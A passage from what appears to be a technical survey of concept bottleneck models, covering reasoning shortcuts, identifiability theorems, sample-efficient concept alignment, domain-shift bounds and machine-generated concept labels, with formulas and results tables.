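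The other three remedies need no extra labels. Reconstruction trains a second network to rebuild the image from the concepts and some additional style variables. If the style variables carry no information about the concepts, the model must keep different concept combinations distinct, which leaves the 24 recodings. Entropy maximisation rewards the model for using all concept values equally often. It takes less computation but is weaker, because two units that both output the XOR satisfy it when the four XOR combinations are equally common. Contrastive learning trains the model to predict similar concepts for two altered copies of an image, such as a cropped and a blurred one, and different concepts for different images. This discourages merging combinations, but Bortolotti and colleagues derive no exact count for it.

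In the tests, none of the three improved the concepts or the head on MNIST-SumParity beyond what concept labels achieved, alone or together. Contrastive learning did consistently reduce collapse. These results partly agree with the theory, because values can be distinct and still have the wrong meaning. But with separate processing, an extractor that keeps all ten digits distinct and predicts parity perfectly could differ from the truth only by a relabelling, which the matching step would correct. Reconstruction's failure on this task therefore suggests that the penalty did not enforce the constraint in training, rather than that the constraint was too weak.

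Combining constraints can rule out shortcuts that remain under each one alone. In the XOR case, reconstruction leaves 16 joint shortcuts and a supervised head leaves 12, but using both leaves none. Four pairs still satisfy both constraints, but they don't count as shortcuts because they only swap or reverse the concepts.

### Later work and checking a task in advance

Two approaches from 2025 try to remove shortcuts with little or no concept annotation. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each input with prototypes (representative points for each concept value) and needs very few labelled examples. If inputs with the same concept value form clusters in the network's internal representation, the number of deterministic shortcuts falls considerably. The method improved the learned concepts on a digit task, an abstract-shape task and BDD-OIA. It depends on the clusters matching the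 intended concepts, so a representation that groups birds by species would be a poor starting point for learning crown colour.

The other approach adds a sparsity penalty to label supervision. Bortolotti and colleagues cite concurrent work by Goyal and others, who prove that a CBM variant trained this way recovers the intended concepts. This is consistent with the argument about the 24 recodings, which assumes that nothing favours one perfect solution over another, because a sparsity penalty does favour some solutions. The survey by Marconato and colleagues still lists finding effective remedies that don't require significant annotation as an open problem.

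*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the check as a constraint satisfaction problem, where the goal is to find every assignment of concepts that obeys the known rules. If there is exactly one, the task has no shortcuts. The paper covers models with fixed rules and traces shortcuts to symmetries in those rules. One source is a set of rules that splits into unconnected parts. For example, if we know only that two images show digits adding up to 1 and two others show digits adding up to 5, we can swap the digits within either pair. Another source is modular arithmetic. If only the sum of two digits modulo 4 matters, adding 2 to both leaves that result unchanged.

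Bortolotti and colleagues extended an existing program, count-rss, to also count joint shortcuts when the head is learned. Exact counting soon becomes impractical, so they used an approximate counter for the harder cases. They estimate that MNIST-SumParity with eight possible digit values has about $5\times10^{20}$ joint shortcuts.

A single shortcut is enough to show that the data do not determine the concepts, so one can decide whether a task is safe without counting every shortcut. A shortcut can often be found by hand. With a fixed head, one looks for two concept combinations that have the same label and checks whether the extractor could output one in place of the other. With a learned head, one checks whether the extractor could merge or recode combinations without losing information about the label. Each candidate then has to be checked against the concept labels, the separation of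 objects and any other training constraints that might rule it out.

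## Recovering concepts from a few concept labels

Task labels alone cannot determine two or more concepts, and labelling every concept on every training image is expensive. A two-stage method needs fewer concept labels. First, an encoder learns from unlabelled images a set of coordinates that each track one of the variables behind the images. A few concept labels are then used to match coordinates to concepts. In favourable simulations, 20 to 100 labelled examples were enough for this second stage. The first stage is less reliable because it depends on assumptions about how images are generated, and these have failed even in a simple optical experiment.

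### Why the first stage needs an extra signal

Causal representation learning studies the first stage. It assumes that hidden variables $z_1,\dots,z_d$, which may influence one another, produce each observation through an unknown mixing function $h$, so that $x=h(z)$, perhaps with added noise. For a computer-generated picture of a cow, the variables could be the cow's position, its colour and the angle of the spotlight. The aim is to learn an encoder that undoes $h$, usually with identifiability up to permutation and element-wise transformation. This means that each learned coordinate is an invertible function of one hidden variable, but the order and scale of the coordinates are arbitrary.

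An encoder cannot recover the hidden variables from images from a single source without further assumptions. Suppose two hidden variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are independent and standard normal. Then $u_1=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $u_2=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ are also independent and standard normal. An encoder that returns $u$ fits the images as well as one that returns $z$, although each coordinate of $u$ mixes both variables.

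A second set of images can rule out the mixture. Suppose $z_1$ has variance 4 in the new set, $z_2$ is unchanged, and the two are still independent. The mixed coordinates now have a correlation of 0.6, so they cannot satisfy a model that requires independent coordinates in every set.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this argument. It uses the log ratio of the hidden variables' density in each environment to their density in a reference environment. Under the paper's conditions, if two models fit the same environments, the transformation that links their hidden variables must preserve these log ratios. In the example, the log ratio is $\tfrac38z_1^2$ plus a constant, which singles out $z_1$. Identifiability then depends on which transformations remain possible.

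Other signals can serve the same purpose, including interventions on the hidden variables, consecutive video frames, several views of one scene, or class labels. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves finite-sample guarantees for this stage that need only a logarithmic number of interventions, even if nobody knows which variables each intervention changed. However, it assumes the mixing function is a matrix, which is too simple for photographs.

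### Matching coordinates to named concepts

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, take a good encoder as given and study the second stage. Let $m_1,\dots,m_d$ be its coordinates. They assume that each coordinate, and also each named concept, is an invertible function of one hidden variable. Every concept is then a function of a single coordinate:

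$$c_i=T_i\big(m_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

The permutation $\pi$ and the functions $T_i$ make up the alignment map. The encoder followed by this map is a concept extractor, and a builder can train a label head on its output. If the assumption holds exactly, each score depends only on its own concept, so there is no leakage.

Once $\pi$ is known, the rest is $d$ separate regressions with one input each, which need far fewer labels than learning concepts from pixels. The harder part is finding $\pi$. The linear estimator passes each coordinate through $p$ fixed functions, written $\varphi$. With $p=1$ this can be the coordinate itself, and with larger $p$ it can be a set of splines that together fit a curve. The estimator then regresses each concept on all the transformed coordinates:

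$$\hat w_i=\arg\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\Big(c_i^{(\ell)}-\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j^\top\varphi\big(m_j^{(\ell)}\big)\Big)^2+\lambda\sqrt p\,\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lVert w_j\rVert .$$

This penalty, called the Group Lasso, tends to set all $p$ weights of an irrelevant coordinate to zero together. The coordinate with the longest remaining weight vector is the best candidate for concept $i$. Since two concepts may have the same best candidate, a final step matches concepts to coordinates one-to-one so that the total length of the matched weight vectors is greatest.

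### How many labels the theorem requires

The finite-sample theorem assumes that the concept labels equal the true function of the coordinate plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. It also limits correlation. After rescaling, the features of different coordinates may have a correlation of at most $1/(14a)$ in the labelled sample, for some $a>1$, with a stricter limit for some pairs when $p>1$. With a suitable $\lambda$, every estimated weight vector is then within a distance $E$ of the true one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

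$$n\ \ge\ \frac{64\,\kappa^2\sigma^2\Big(p+\sqrt{8p\ln(d/\delta)}+8\ln(d/\delta)\Big)}{E^2},\qquad \kappa=1+\frac{24}{7(a-1)}.$$

The matching is correct if $E$ is less than half the length of each concept's true weight vector.

Suppose there are ten concepts, $p=1$, $\delta=0.05$, and each coordinate explains 90% of the variance of its concept. If the coordinates are exactly uncorrelated in the labelled sample, $\kappa=1$ and the formula gives about 1,400 labelled examples. If correlations reach 0.036, so that $a=2$, it gives about 28,000. The number of concepts matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm. Going from ten concepts to a hundred increases the number of labelled examples required by about 40%, although each example then needs a hundred annotations.

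The correlation limit is below 0.072 for every value of $a$. In a random sample of 100 examples, two independent coordinates can easily have a correlation of 0.1 by chance. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the small samples for which the method is most attractive. But it treats the labelled examples as fixed, so a builder can look at the coordinates first and choose examples to label in which they are nearly uncorrelated.

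In experiments, the method works at higher correlations than the proof allows. Fokkema and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 60 coordinates, 1,250 examples and correlations of up to 0.99. It still made few matching errors at high correlations, provided they tuned $\lambda$ well. At a correlation of 0.99, only 2% of one coordinate's variance is independent of the other, so the labels can determine the match only from small differences, and at a correlation of 1 no number of labels can determine it.

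The second estimator replaces the fixed functions with a kernel method, which can fit a much wider range of curves. Its guarantee is only asymptotic. The probability of a correct matching tends to 1 if $\lambda$ shrinks to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, for instance as $n^{-1/4}$. A builder can use this to adjust $\lambda$ as data accumulate, but not to decide how many labels to collect.

Both guarantees apply to numerical concepts such as position or size. A yes-or-no concept cannot be an invertible function of a continuous coordinate, so the theory does not cover the bird attributes in CUB.

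### Results on simulated data

Fokkema and colleagues tested the estimators on encoders from variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an input into a few coordinates and rebuild it from them. In the first dataset, a random neural network turns ten hidden variables into 20 numbers, and the encoder also receives actions that each affect a few of these variables. The second, Temporal Causal3DIdent, contains computer-generated images of objects such as a teapot or a cow, whose position, rotation, shape, colour and lighting change.

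The table shows the share of concepts that the linear estimator matched to the wrong coordinate. The last two columns show how much of a concept's variance the matched coordinate explains ($R^2$) with 10,000 labels, using a linear function or a small neural network.

| Data and encoder | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | $R^2$, linear | $R^2$, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
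| Actions, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Actions, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Images, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Matching concepts takes few labels when the encoder is good. DMS-VAE, designed for data in which each action affects few variables, needed only 20 labels. The neural network baseline matched concepts about as well on the images, but took around 100 times as much computing time.

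A correct matching can still produce poor concepts. With iVAE on the action data, every match was correct at 10,000 labels, yet the matched coordinates explained only about 30% of the variance of the concepts. This figure barely changed between 1,000 and 10,000 labels, and a more flexible function hardly helped, so the encoder is the main cause. On the images, part of the shortfall comes from the linear function, which fits angles and hues poorly.

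The image results also depend on supervision that the label counts don't include. Both image encoders were trained on a sequence of 250,000 steps and a record of which variables an intervention had changed at each step. That record already distinguishes the variables, and CITRIS-VAE uses it to assign coordinates to them, so Fokkema and colleagues had to shuffle this assignment to create a matching problem. The phrase "without interventions" in their subtitle is true only of the alignment stage.

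### Three other identifiability results

Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, prove that an encoder can recover concepts under different assumptions, using only task labels. They assume that the label influences the concepts, as a disease changes the shape of a lung, and that the concepts are independent and Gaussian given the label. They also assume that other features, such as scanner settings, do not depend on the label. If the concepts' means and variances change enough from one label value to another, their method recovers the concepts up to order and scale with unlimited data.

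This is consistent with the finding that task labels alone leave discrete concepts undetermined. Here the model must also reproduce the images, and its concepts must be independent given each label, which rules out most recodings. The label serves the same purpose as the second set of images in the earlier example.

The method trains two encoders with one shared decoder. One encoder receives the label and makes the concepts identifiable, while the other receives only the image and feeds a simple classifier. On three datasets of objects with known properties, accuracy was above 99%, and changing one coordinate at a time visibly changed one property, such as size or colour. When Taeb and colleagues trained only the predictive part, several properties changed together. Recovery was also worse when the data had one task label instead of several.

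The independence assumption is doubtful for birds. Males and females of one species often differ in several colours, so crown and wing colour can be related even within a species. In the knee data, the assumed direction of influence is also doubtful, because radiologists assign the grade from features such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, do not try to recover all the hidden variables. They define a concept as a direction $a$ in a hidden representation $z$, with value $\langle a,z\rangle$. The data consist of a base dataset and several filtered ones, for example one that keeps only pictures of dark red objects. If the filter aims for a value $b$ and makes Gaussian errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the log ratio between the filtered and base densities is

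$$-\frac{\langle a,z\rangle^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{b\,\langle a,z\rangle}{\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

This depends on the image only through the value of the concept. Training a network with a last layer of this form to distinguish filtered images from base images therefore favors learning that value. If the filters are varied enough, $n$ concepts typically need $n+2$ datasets, including the base one. Five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional representation would then typically need seven datasets, whereas Rajendran and colleagues estimate that earlier methods would need about 1,000. Under the theorem, concept values can be recovered up to order, scale and shift, even if the concepts are correlated in the base dataset.

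They tested recovery on artificial data with two to four concepts. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between each true variable and its matched coordinate, was between 0.86 and 0.98. They also used the theory to steer a language model towards truthful answers, but for this they assumed that truthfulness was already a direction in the model's representation.

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop the assumptions of linearity and Gaussian distributions and compare classes instead. In their example, sharks are ocean predators with sleek bodies, and turtles are ocean animals with shells. Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from every shark concept. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle concepts, but not from each other.

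Zheng and colleagues need a condition called Structural Diversity to separate all the concepts that depend on the class. For each concept, there must be one class that has it and a group of classes that lack it but together have every other concept. The condition fails if one concept occurs only in classes that also have another. For example, if every species with a blue crown also had blue wings, the theorem would not guarantee a separate coordinate for blue wings. They give the example of dog breeds that share features such as "barks" and "furry" but have no distinguishing ones. Their theorems about pairs of classes can still separate some concepts when the condition fails.

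| Result | Extra signal | Main assumptions | Recovery up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taeb and colleagues | Task labels | The label influences the concepts, which are Gaussian and independent given the label | Order and scale |
| Rajendran and colleagues | A base dataset and at least $n+1$ filtered ones | Concepts are directions in a hidden representation, and filtering errors are Gaussian | Order, scale and shift |
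| Zheng and colleagues | Classes with different sets of concepts | Concepts are independent given the class, and Structural Diversity holds | Order and any invertible function of each concept |

These theorems compare exact distributions, so none gives the number of images needed. They also don't name the concepts, so a builder would still need the alignment stage. That stage can use a linear function with $p=1$ after the first two methods, but it needs splines or kernels after the third.

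### Whether the assumptions hold for real images

Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind ordinary photographs, so failures are hard to detect. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided this problem by building the scene themselves. A camera points down a tunnel at a light source through two rotating polarising filters. Five settings control the picture: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles of the two filters. A supervised model could recover all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

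They then tested a method that learns from interventions, using 10,000 images from each of six environments, with settings drawn to match the method's assumptions. Its MCC was only 0.285, but rose to 0.891 when they replaced the camera images with similar ones from a noise-free simulator. Gamella and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the real images: the light flickers, the sensors add errors, and the filter angles change how strong these effects are. Many identifiability theorems, including the framework of Fokkema and colleagues, allow only additive noise in the image.

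A method that learns from several views failed as well. It did not recover a filter's angle, even though one view contained a sensor reading almost perfectly correlated with that angle. Most of the methods tested also failed on the simulated data, so noise cannot be the only problem.

In more realistic simulations, methods often capture the hidden variables jointly without separating them. In *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of detailed simulated scenes, a contrastive method's coordinates together contained nearly all the information about the hidden variables in three physics scenes (average $R^2$ of 0.97), but individual coordinates did not correspond to individual variables (MCC of 0.43). The low MCC is unsurprising because the method aims to recover groups of variables, but a CBM needs each coordinate to correspond to one variable.

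### Whether a recovered variable is the named concept

Even a perfect encoder recovers the variables that generated the images, which may not be the ones people name. Taeb and colleagues changed one encoder coordinate at a time and interpreted the resulting changes in chest X-rays as "heart shape" and "lung shape". Zheng and colleagues found "sleeve length" in pictures of clothing the same way. These names are plausible but rest on visual inspection. A coordinate that combined lung shape with the patient's posture might also have been named "lung shape".

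Filtered datasets have a similar weakness. If someone used CUB's species-level labels to collect pictures for "blue crown", Rajendran and colleagues' method would at best recover whatever distinguishes the selected species.

The concept labels used in the alignment stage allow a partial check. A builder can predict each concept on held-out examples, first from its matched coordinate and then from all the coordinates together. If the concept is an equal mixture of two independent hidden variables, the matched coordinate explains only half of its variance, while all the coordinates together explain all of it. A large gap between the two results means either that the encoder has mixed the variables or that the named concept doesn't correspond to a single variable. In both cases, the one-to-one alignment map is wrong for that concept.

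A small gap is reassuring only for the concept combinations in the labelled examples. If crown and wing colour always agree in those examples, matching each coordinate to its concept requires labels for birds on which the two coordinates disagree. If the unlabelled images contain no such birds either, the encoder's training data provide no evidence for separating crown colour from wing colour.

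## Using concept labels from another dataset or from a vision-language model

A builder who has no concept labels for the task images can fit the concept extractor on another dataset that people have already annotated, or have a vision-language model, which relates images to text, label the task images. Both methods can produce wrong concepts while task accuracy stays high. This is a risk with another dataset when the network represents its images differently from the task images, and with a vision-language model when the model's labeling mistakes follow a pattern that the network can learn. A few hundred human labels on task images are better evidence of whether the network learned the intended concepts than the available risk bounds.

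### Measuring how far apart two datasets are

Suppose a builder needs the concept "striped" for animal photographs and finds it labeled in the Broden dataset. To make a post-hoc CBM, the builder fits a linear classifier that separates the frozen network's activations for striped and unstriped Broden images, then applies it to the activations for the animal photographs. This works if stripes on a curtain and stripes on a zebra shift the activations in the same direction.

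The HΔH-divergence measures how badly this can go wrong. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers the builder could have fitted, such as all linear classifiers on the activations $a$. Let $P_S$ be the distribution of activations in the borrowed dataset (the source) and $P_T$ their distribution in the task images (the target). Then

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|P_S[h(a)\ne h'(a)]-P_T[h(a)\ne h'(a)]\big|.$$

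For each pair of classifiers, the formula compares how often they disagree on the two datasets. The divergence is twice the largest gap over all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. If $h'$ is the correct rule for "striped", then $h$ disagrees with $h'$ exactly when $h$ is wrong, so the error of $h$ can grow by at most half the divergence from one dataset to the other.

Nobody can search all pairs of classifiers, so the usual estimate comes from a discriminator, a classifier trained to guess which dataset an image came from. Suppose we test it on equal numbers of images from both. If it assigns a share $p$ of task images and a share $q$ of borrowed images to the task, its error rate is $\epsilon=\tfrac12[(1-p)+q]$, so $p-q=1-2\epsilon$. This is the gap between the datasets on one region of activation space, and doubling it gives the estimate

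$$\hat d=2(1-2\epsilon).$$

A discriminator that does no better than chance gives 0, and a perfect one gives 2.

The estimate tends to be too low when the discriminator is linear, because the definition covers every region where two linear classifiers disagree, and a single linear classifier cannot pick out some of these regions. For example, if the borrowed images lie in a band with task images on both sides, separating them takes two lines.

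### The bound on concept error after a shift

Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a theorem of Ben-David and others from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another. Let $R_S$ and $R_T$ be the expected absolute error of a concept score on the borrowed and task images. With high probability,

$$R_T\le R_S+\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\Omega+\lambda^*.$$

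- $R_S$ is the error on the borrowed dataset, which held-out images from that dataset can estimate.
- $\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is the penalty for the difference between the images. With the discriminator's estimate it equals $1-2\epsilon$.
- $\Omega$ allows for finite samples. It grows with the flexibility of the classifiers and shrinks as the number of images grows.
- $\lambda^*$ is the smallest total error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ could have on the two datasets together.

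If a concept has an error of 2% on the borrowed images and the discriminator has $\epsilon=0.10$, the penalty is $1-0.20=0.80$, so the bound is at least 82%. A coin toss has an expected error of 50%, so this bound gives no useful guarantee. At the same 2% error, the bound drops below 50% only if $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.26. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.46, which means the discriminator can hardly tell the datasets apart. Rare concepts need an even tighter bound, because always answering "absent" is wrong only 10% of the time if a tenth of the images are striped.

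These figures leave out $\Omega$, which in the original theorem is $4\sqrt{(2D\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta))/m}$ for $m$ images from each dataset. Here $D$ is the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that equals 513 for linear classifiers on 512 features. With 10,000 images from each dataset and 95% confidence, $\Omega$ is about 4, so the full bound is vacuous even if the datasets are identical. Reducing $\Omega$ to 0.1 would take about 30 million images from each.

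Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\Omega$ as a constant and use $\hat d$ to compare datasets, which it does better. Across pairs of four synthetic datasets, $\hat d$ had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error. Between Broden and CUB the correlation was above 0.85, but two datasets give only four source-target pairs, two of which pair a dataset with itself.

In these tests, the positive examples of each concept came from one dataset and the negative examples from the other. When the datasets look different, a classifier can separate the examples by style alone, so part of the measured error may come from this design. A builder can avoid the problem by taking both kinds of example from the same dataset.

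A high $\hat d$ warns that the concepts may be wrong but doesn't prove it, since the discriminator may rely on a harmless difference such as image compression. Labelling task images is a more direct check. If 200 randomly chosen task images are labelled for one concept, then with 95% confidence the true error rate for that concept is at most 8.7 percentage points above the measured rate.

### The concept must mean the same thing in both datasets

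The argument for ignoring $\lambda^*$ assumes covariate shift, meaning that the images may differ between the datasets but the concept label for any given image has the same distribution in both. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that one rule is then correct for both datasets, which makes $\lambda^*$ negligible. But $\mathcal H$ must also contain a classifier that can express this rule. If the frozen network represents stripes on fabric and stripes on fur along different directions, no linear classifier may work for both, even though "striped" has the same meaning in each dataset.

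The assumption is often doubtful. To compare CUB with Broden, Schmalwasser and colleagues matched "bill" to "beak", which is safe, but also "upperparts" to "body", which is a broader term. CUB's species-level labels are also a problem, because an annotator looking at the photograph would sometimes disagree with them.

A discriminator cannot detect a change in a concept's definition because its only input is images. If two datasets contained the same photographs but used opposite definitions of "striped", $\epsilon$ would be 0.5 and the estimated divergence would be zero. The mismatch would increase only $\lambda^*$, which nobody can estimate without concept labels on the task images.

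### When mistakes in surrogate labels do no harm

Labelling the task images with a vision-language model avoids the shift between datasets but introduces wrong labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition under which these wrong labels do no harm. Let $c$ be the true value of a concept, $\tilde c$ its surrogate label, and $\delta=\tilde c-c$ the label error. The extractor computes its prediction $\hat c$ from a linear function of the activations $a$, which include a constant 1 for the intercept. With either least squares or a sigmoid with cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss on one image is proportional to the prediction error times the activations.

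Training on the surrogate labels stops where the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb E[(\hat c-\tilde c)\,a]=0.$$

At the same weights, the gradient of the loss on the true labels is

$$\mathbb E[(\hat c-c)\,a]=\mathbb E[(\hat c-\tilde c)\,a]+\mathbb E[(\tilde c-c)\,a]=\mathbb E[\delta\,a].$$

Both losses are convex, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. The weights learned from surrogate labels therefore also minimize the loss on the true labels exactly when $\mathbb E[\delta a_j]=0$ for every activation $a_j$. One activation is the constant 1, so this condition means that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with every other activation.

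"Best" here means the best linear extractor on this frozen network. If the network encodes only species and not crown colour, the best extractor for "blue crown" still relies on species, even with perfect labels.

Consistent mistakes violate the condition. Suppose 40% of photographs show water and 10% show boats, all of them on water, and a model labels every picture of water "boat". The model is wrong on the 30% of photographs that show water but no boat, so its errors correlate with any activation that responds to water. An extractor trained on these labels learns to detect water. It matches its training labels perfectly but is wrong on the same 30% of photographs, and training it on more of the model's labels doesn't reduce this error.

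Now suppose the model labels boats correctly but someone flips 30% of the labels at random. The average label is then 0.7 for photographs with a boat and 0.3 for those without. If the activations distinguish the two kinds of photograph, an extractor trained on enough of them will approach these averages, and rounding its output at 0.5 will give the right answer every time. The labels are wrong as often as before, but the errors are unrelated to water, so the extractor doesn't learn to detect water from them.

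Random flips do not meet the condition exactly, though. With a flip rate of $\rho$, the average error is $\rho(1-2c)$, which is $+\rho$ when the concept is absent and $-\rho$ when it is present. The errors therefore correlate with any activation that tracks the concept. In least squares, the effect is to shrink each score $s$ towards one half:

$$s\;\mapsto\;\tfrac12+(1-2\rho)\big(s-\tfrac12\big).$$

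With $\rho=0.3$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.66. For $\rho<\tfrac12$ the score stays on the same side of 0.5, so hard concepts don't change and soft concepts only move closer to 0.5.

One-sided mistakes are more harmful, even when they are random. If a model misses 60% of boats and never detects a boat that isn't there, the average label for photographs with a boat is 0.4. After rounding, the extractor detects no boats. Random errors cancel in hard concepts only if the labels are right more than half the time both when the concept is present and when it is absent.

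### Both kinds of borrowing on the Elements dataset

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both approaches on Elements, the synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. They trained a small network on images with several objects, froze it, and used it for a task with one object per image and 36 classes. The first four rows below use correct concept labels from different sets of images. The remaining rows use imperfect labels on the task images. DINOv3 is an image network that, like CLIP, can score how well a picture matches a phrase. Grounding DINO is the object detector that supplies VLG-CBM's labels.

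| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy on its own training labels' distribution | Concept accuracy on the task | Fitted head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
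| True labels with 25% random errors | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The fitted head, trained on the predicted concepts, classified at least 99% of images correctly in every row, so task accuracy would not have revealed any of the failures. Testing an extractor on its own dataset would not always have revealed them either, since the extractor fitted on abstract patterns was 98% accurate on other patterns of the same kind.

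The row with random errors matches the theory. A quarter of the training labels were wrong, but the extractor was 98% accurate against the true labels. The extractor trained on CLIP's labels was 56% accurate against the true labels, and its predictions matched its training labels more often than the first extractor's predictions matched the randomly flipped ones.

Average concept accuracy is hard to interpret here because most concepts are absent from any given image. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, there are between 10 and 13 concepts, and each image has exactly three. Answering "absent" every time would then be right for 70% to 77% of concept values. The extractor trained on Grounding DINO's labels reached 85%, but its oracle head's accuracy was barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. The detector often missed concepts that were present, so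 much of the 85% probably consists of correct "absent" answers.

The second row shows the opposite pattern, with a concept accuracy of only 70% but an almost perfect oracle head. This is probably because the scores rank the concepts correctly but nearly all fall below the cutoff for "present". The extractor's concept directions support this explanation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to directions fitted on true task labels, compared with 0.47 for the abstract patterns. A builder could correct the cutoff with a few labelled task images, without the retraining that a wrong direction requires.

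Cosine similarity is not a reliable test across different designs. It was only 0.02 for the extractor trained with random errors, even though that extractor got 98% of concept values right. Different weight vectors can produce nearly the same predictions when activations are correlated.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking annotation models by the average correlation between their errors and the network's activations, where lower is better. On Elements, the average is 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO. The oracle head gives the opposite ranking. Averaging over activations doesn't account for how many errors there are or which activations matter for the concept. Computing the average also requires true labels, and a builder who has those can measure concept accuracy directly.

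Elements is an unusually hard test for these models because they learned mostly from photographs, and the dataset consists of geometric shapes on white backgrounds. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but did poorly on other concepts, which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute to this difference. The 4% therefore can't be used to estimate how the detector would do on birds. But the errors of all three models also correlated with the network's activations on CUB, so they were not random there either.

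### Foundation models compared with human annotators

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares annotations from foundation models (large pretrained models adapted to many tasks) with the labels supplied with three datasets. These are Shapes3d, which contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts; CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts; and CUB, with its usual 112 attributes. The annotations came from CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The table gives precision (the share of reported concepts that are correct) and recall (the share of true concepts that the model reports), averaged over concepts.

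| Annotator | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

CLIP's figures are somewhat inflated because Debole and colleagues chose the cutoff for each concept using true labels from part of the test set.

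The poor results on Shapes3d fit the explanation given for Elements, since models that can recognise ordinary colours and shapes failed to label them in synthetic scenes. That explanation cannot account for the results on CelebA, which consists of ordinary photographs. Some of CelebA's concepts, such as "attractive", "young" and "pointy nose", have no precise definition, so part of the disagreement may be about what the words mean.

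Grounding DINO's results on CUB may be partly due to how people use detectors to label concepts. People often query the detector only for the concepts listed for the image's class. Because CUB's concept labels are assigned per species, almost any detection would then count as correct, even if the detector had found nothing relevant in the photograph.

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on these annotations and found that how well a model predicted the label often did not match the quality of its concepts. On CUB, the label-free CBM, which learns from CLIP's scores, had nearly the same label F1 as a CBM trained on human concept labels (0.68 against 0.69) but a much lower concept score (0.25 against 0.91). VLG-CBM, trained on Grounding DINO's labels, had a lower label F1 than the label-free CBM (0.60) but a higher concept score (0.79). On CelebA, the label-free CBM predicted the label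 better than the CBM trained on human concept labels (0.99 against 0.95) but had a lower concept score (0.41 against 0.75).

Debole and colleagues define the concept scores as the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking and is 0.5 for random scores. Most of the models trained on machine annotations scored well below that, which would mean they ranked images worse than chance. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where chance level is the frequency of the concept. The order of the models is probably more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

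All models in this comparison used the datasets' own concept lists. In practice, a language model often writes the list, and a photograph cannot show some of the concepts on it. Debole and colleagues found "a loud, harsh cry" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in a published list for birds. A score for either concept can only be a proxy, whichever model supplies the labels.

These results are for CLIP, from 2021, and two other fairly small models. Debole and colleagues expect that larger models might annotate better, at a higher cost. Today's models are far stronger, so anyone building a concept bottleneck model should measure how well their chosen annotator agrees with human labels instead of relying on these figures.

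### Aligning concepts between two domains

A builder who has concept labels for one set of images but only unlabelled images from the task can also train on both. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* with a method called CUDA. It builds on the concept embedding model, which passes the head a vector for each concept.

Training is a contest between two networks. A discriminator tries to tell from the concept vectors whether an image comes from the source or the target. The extractor tries to make that impossible while still predicting the source's concepts and labels. It minimises

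$$L_Y+\lambda_c L_C-\lambda_d\min(L_D,\tau),$$

where $L_Y$ and $L_C$ are the label and concept losses on source images and $L_D$ is the discriminator's loss. The cap $\tau$ is there because the domains may really differ. If 19% of source birds are mainly brown but only 17% of target birds are, forcing the two distributions to match would create errors. Once $L_D$ reaches $\tau$, the extractor gains nothing by making the domains more alike.

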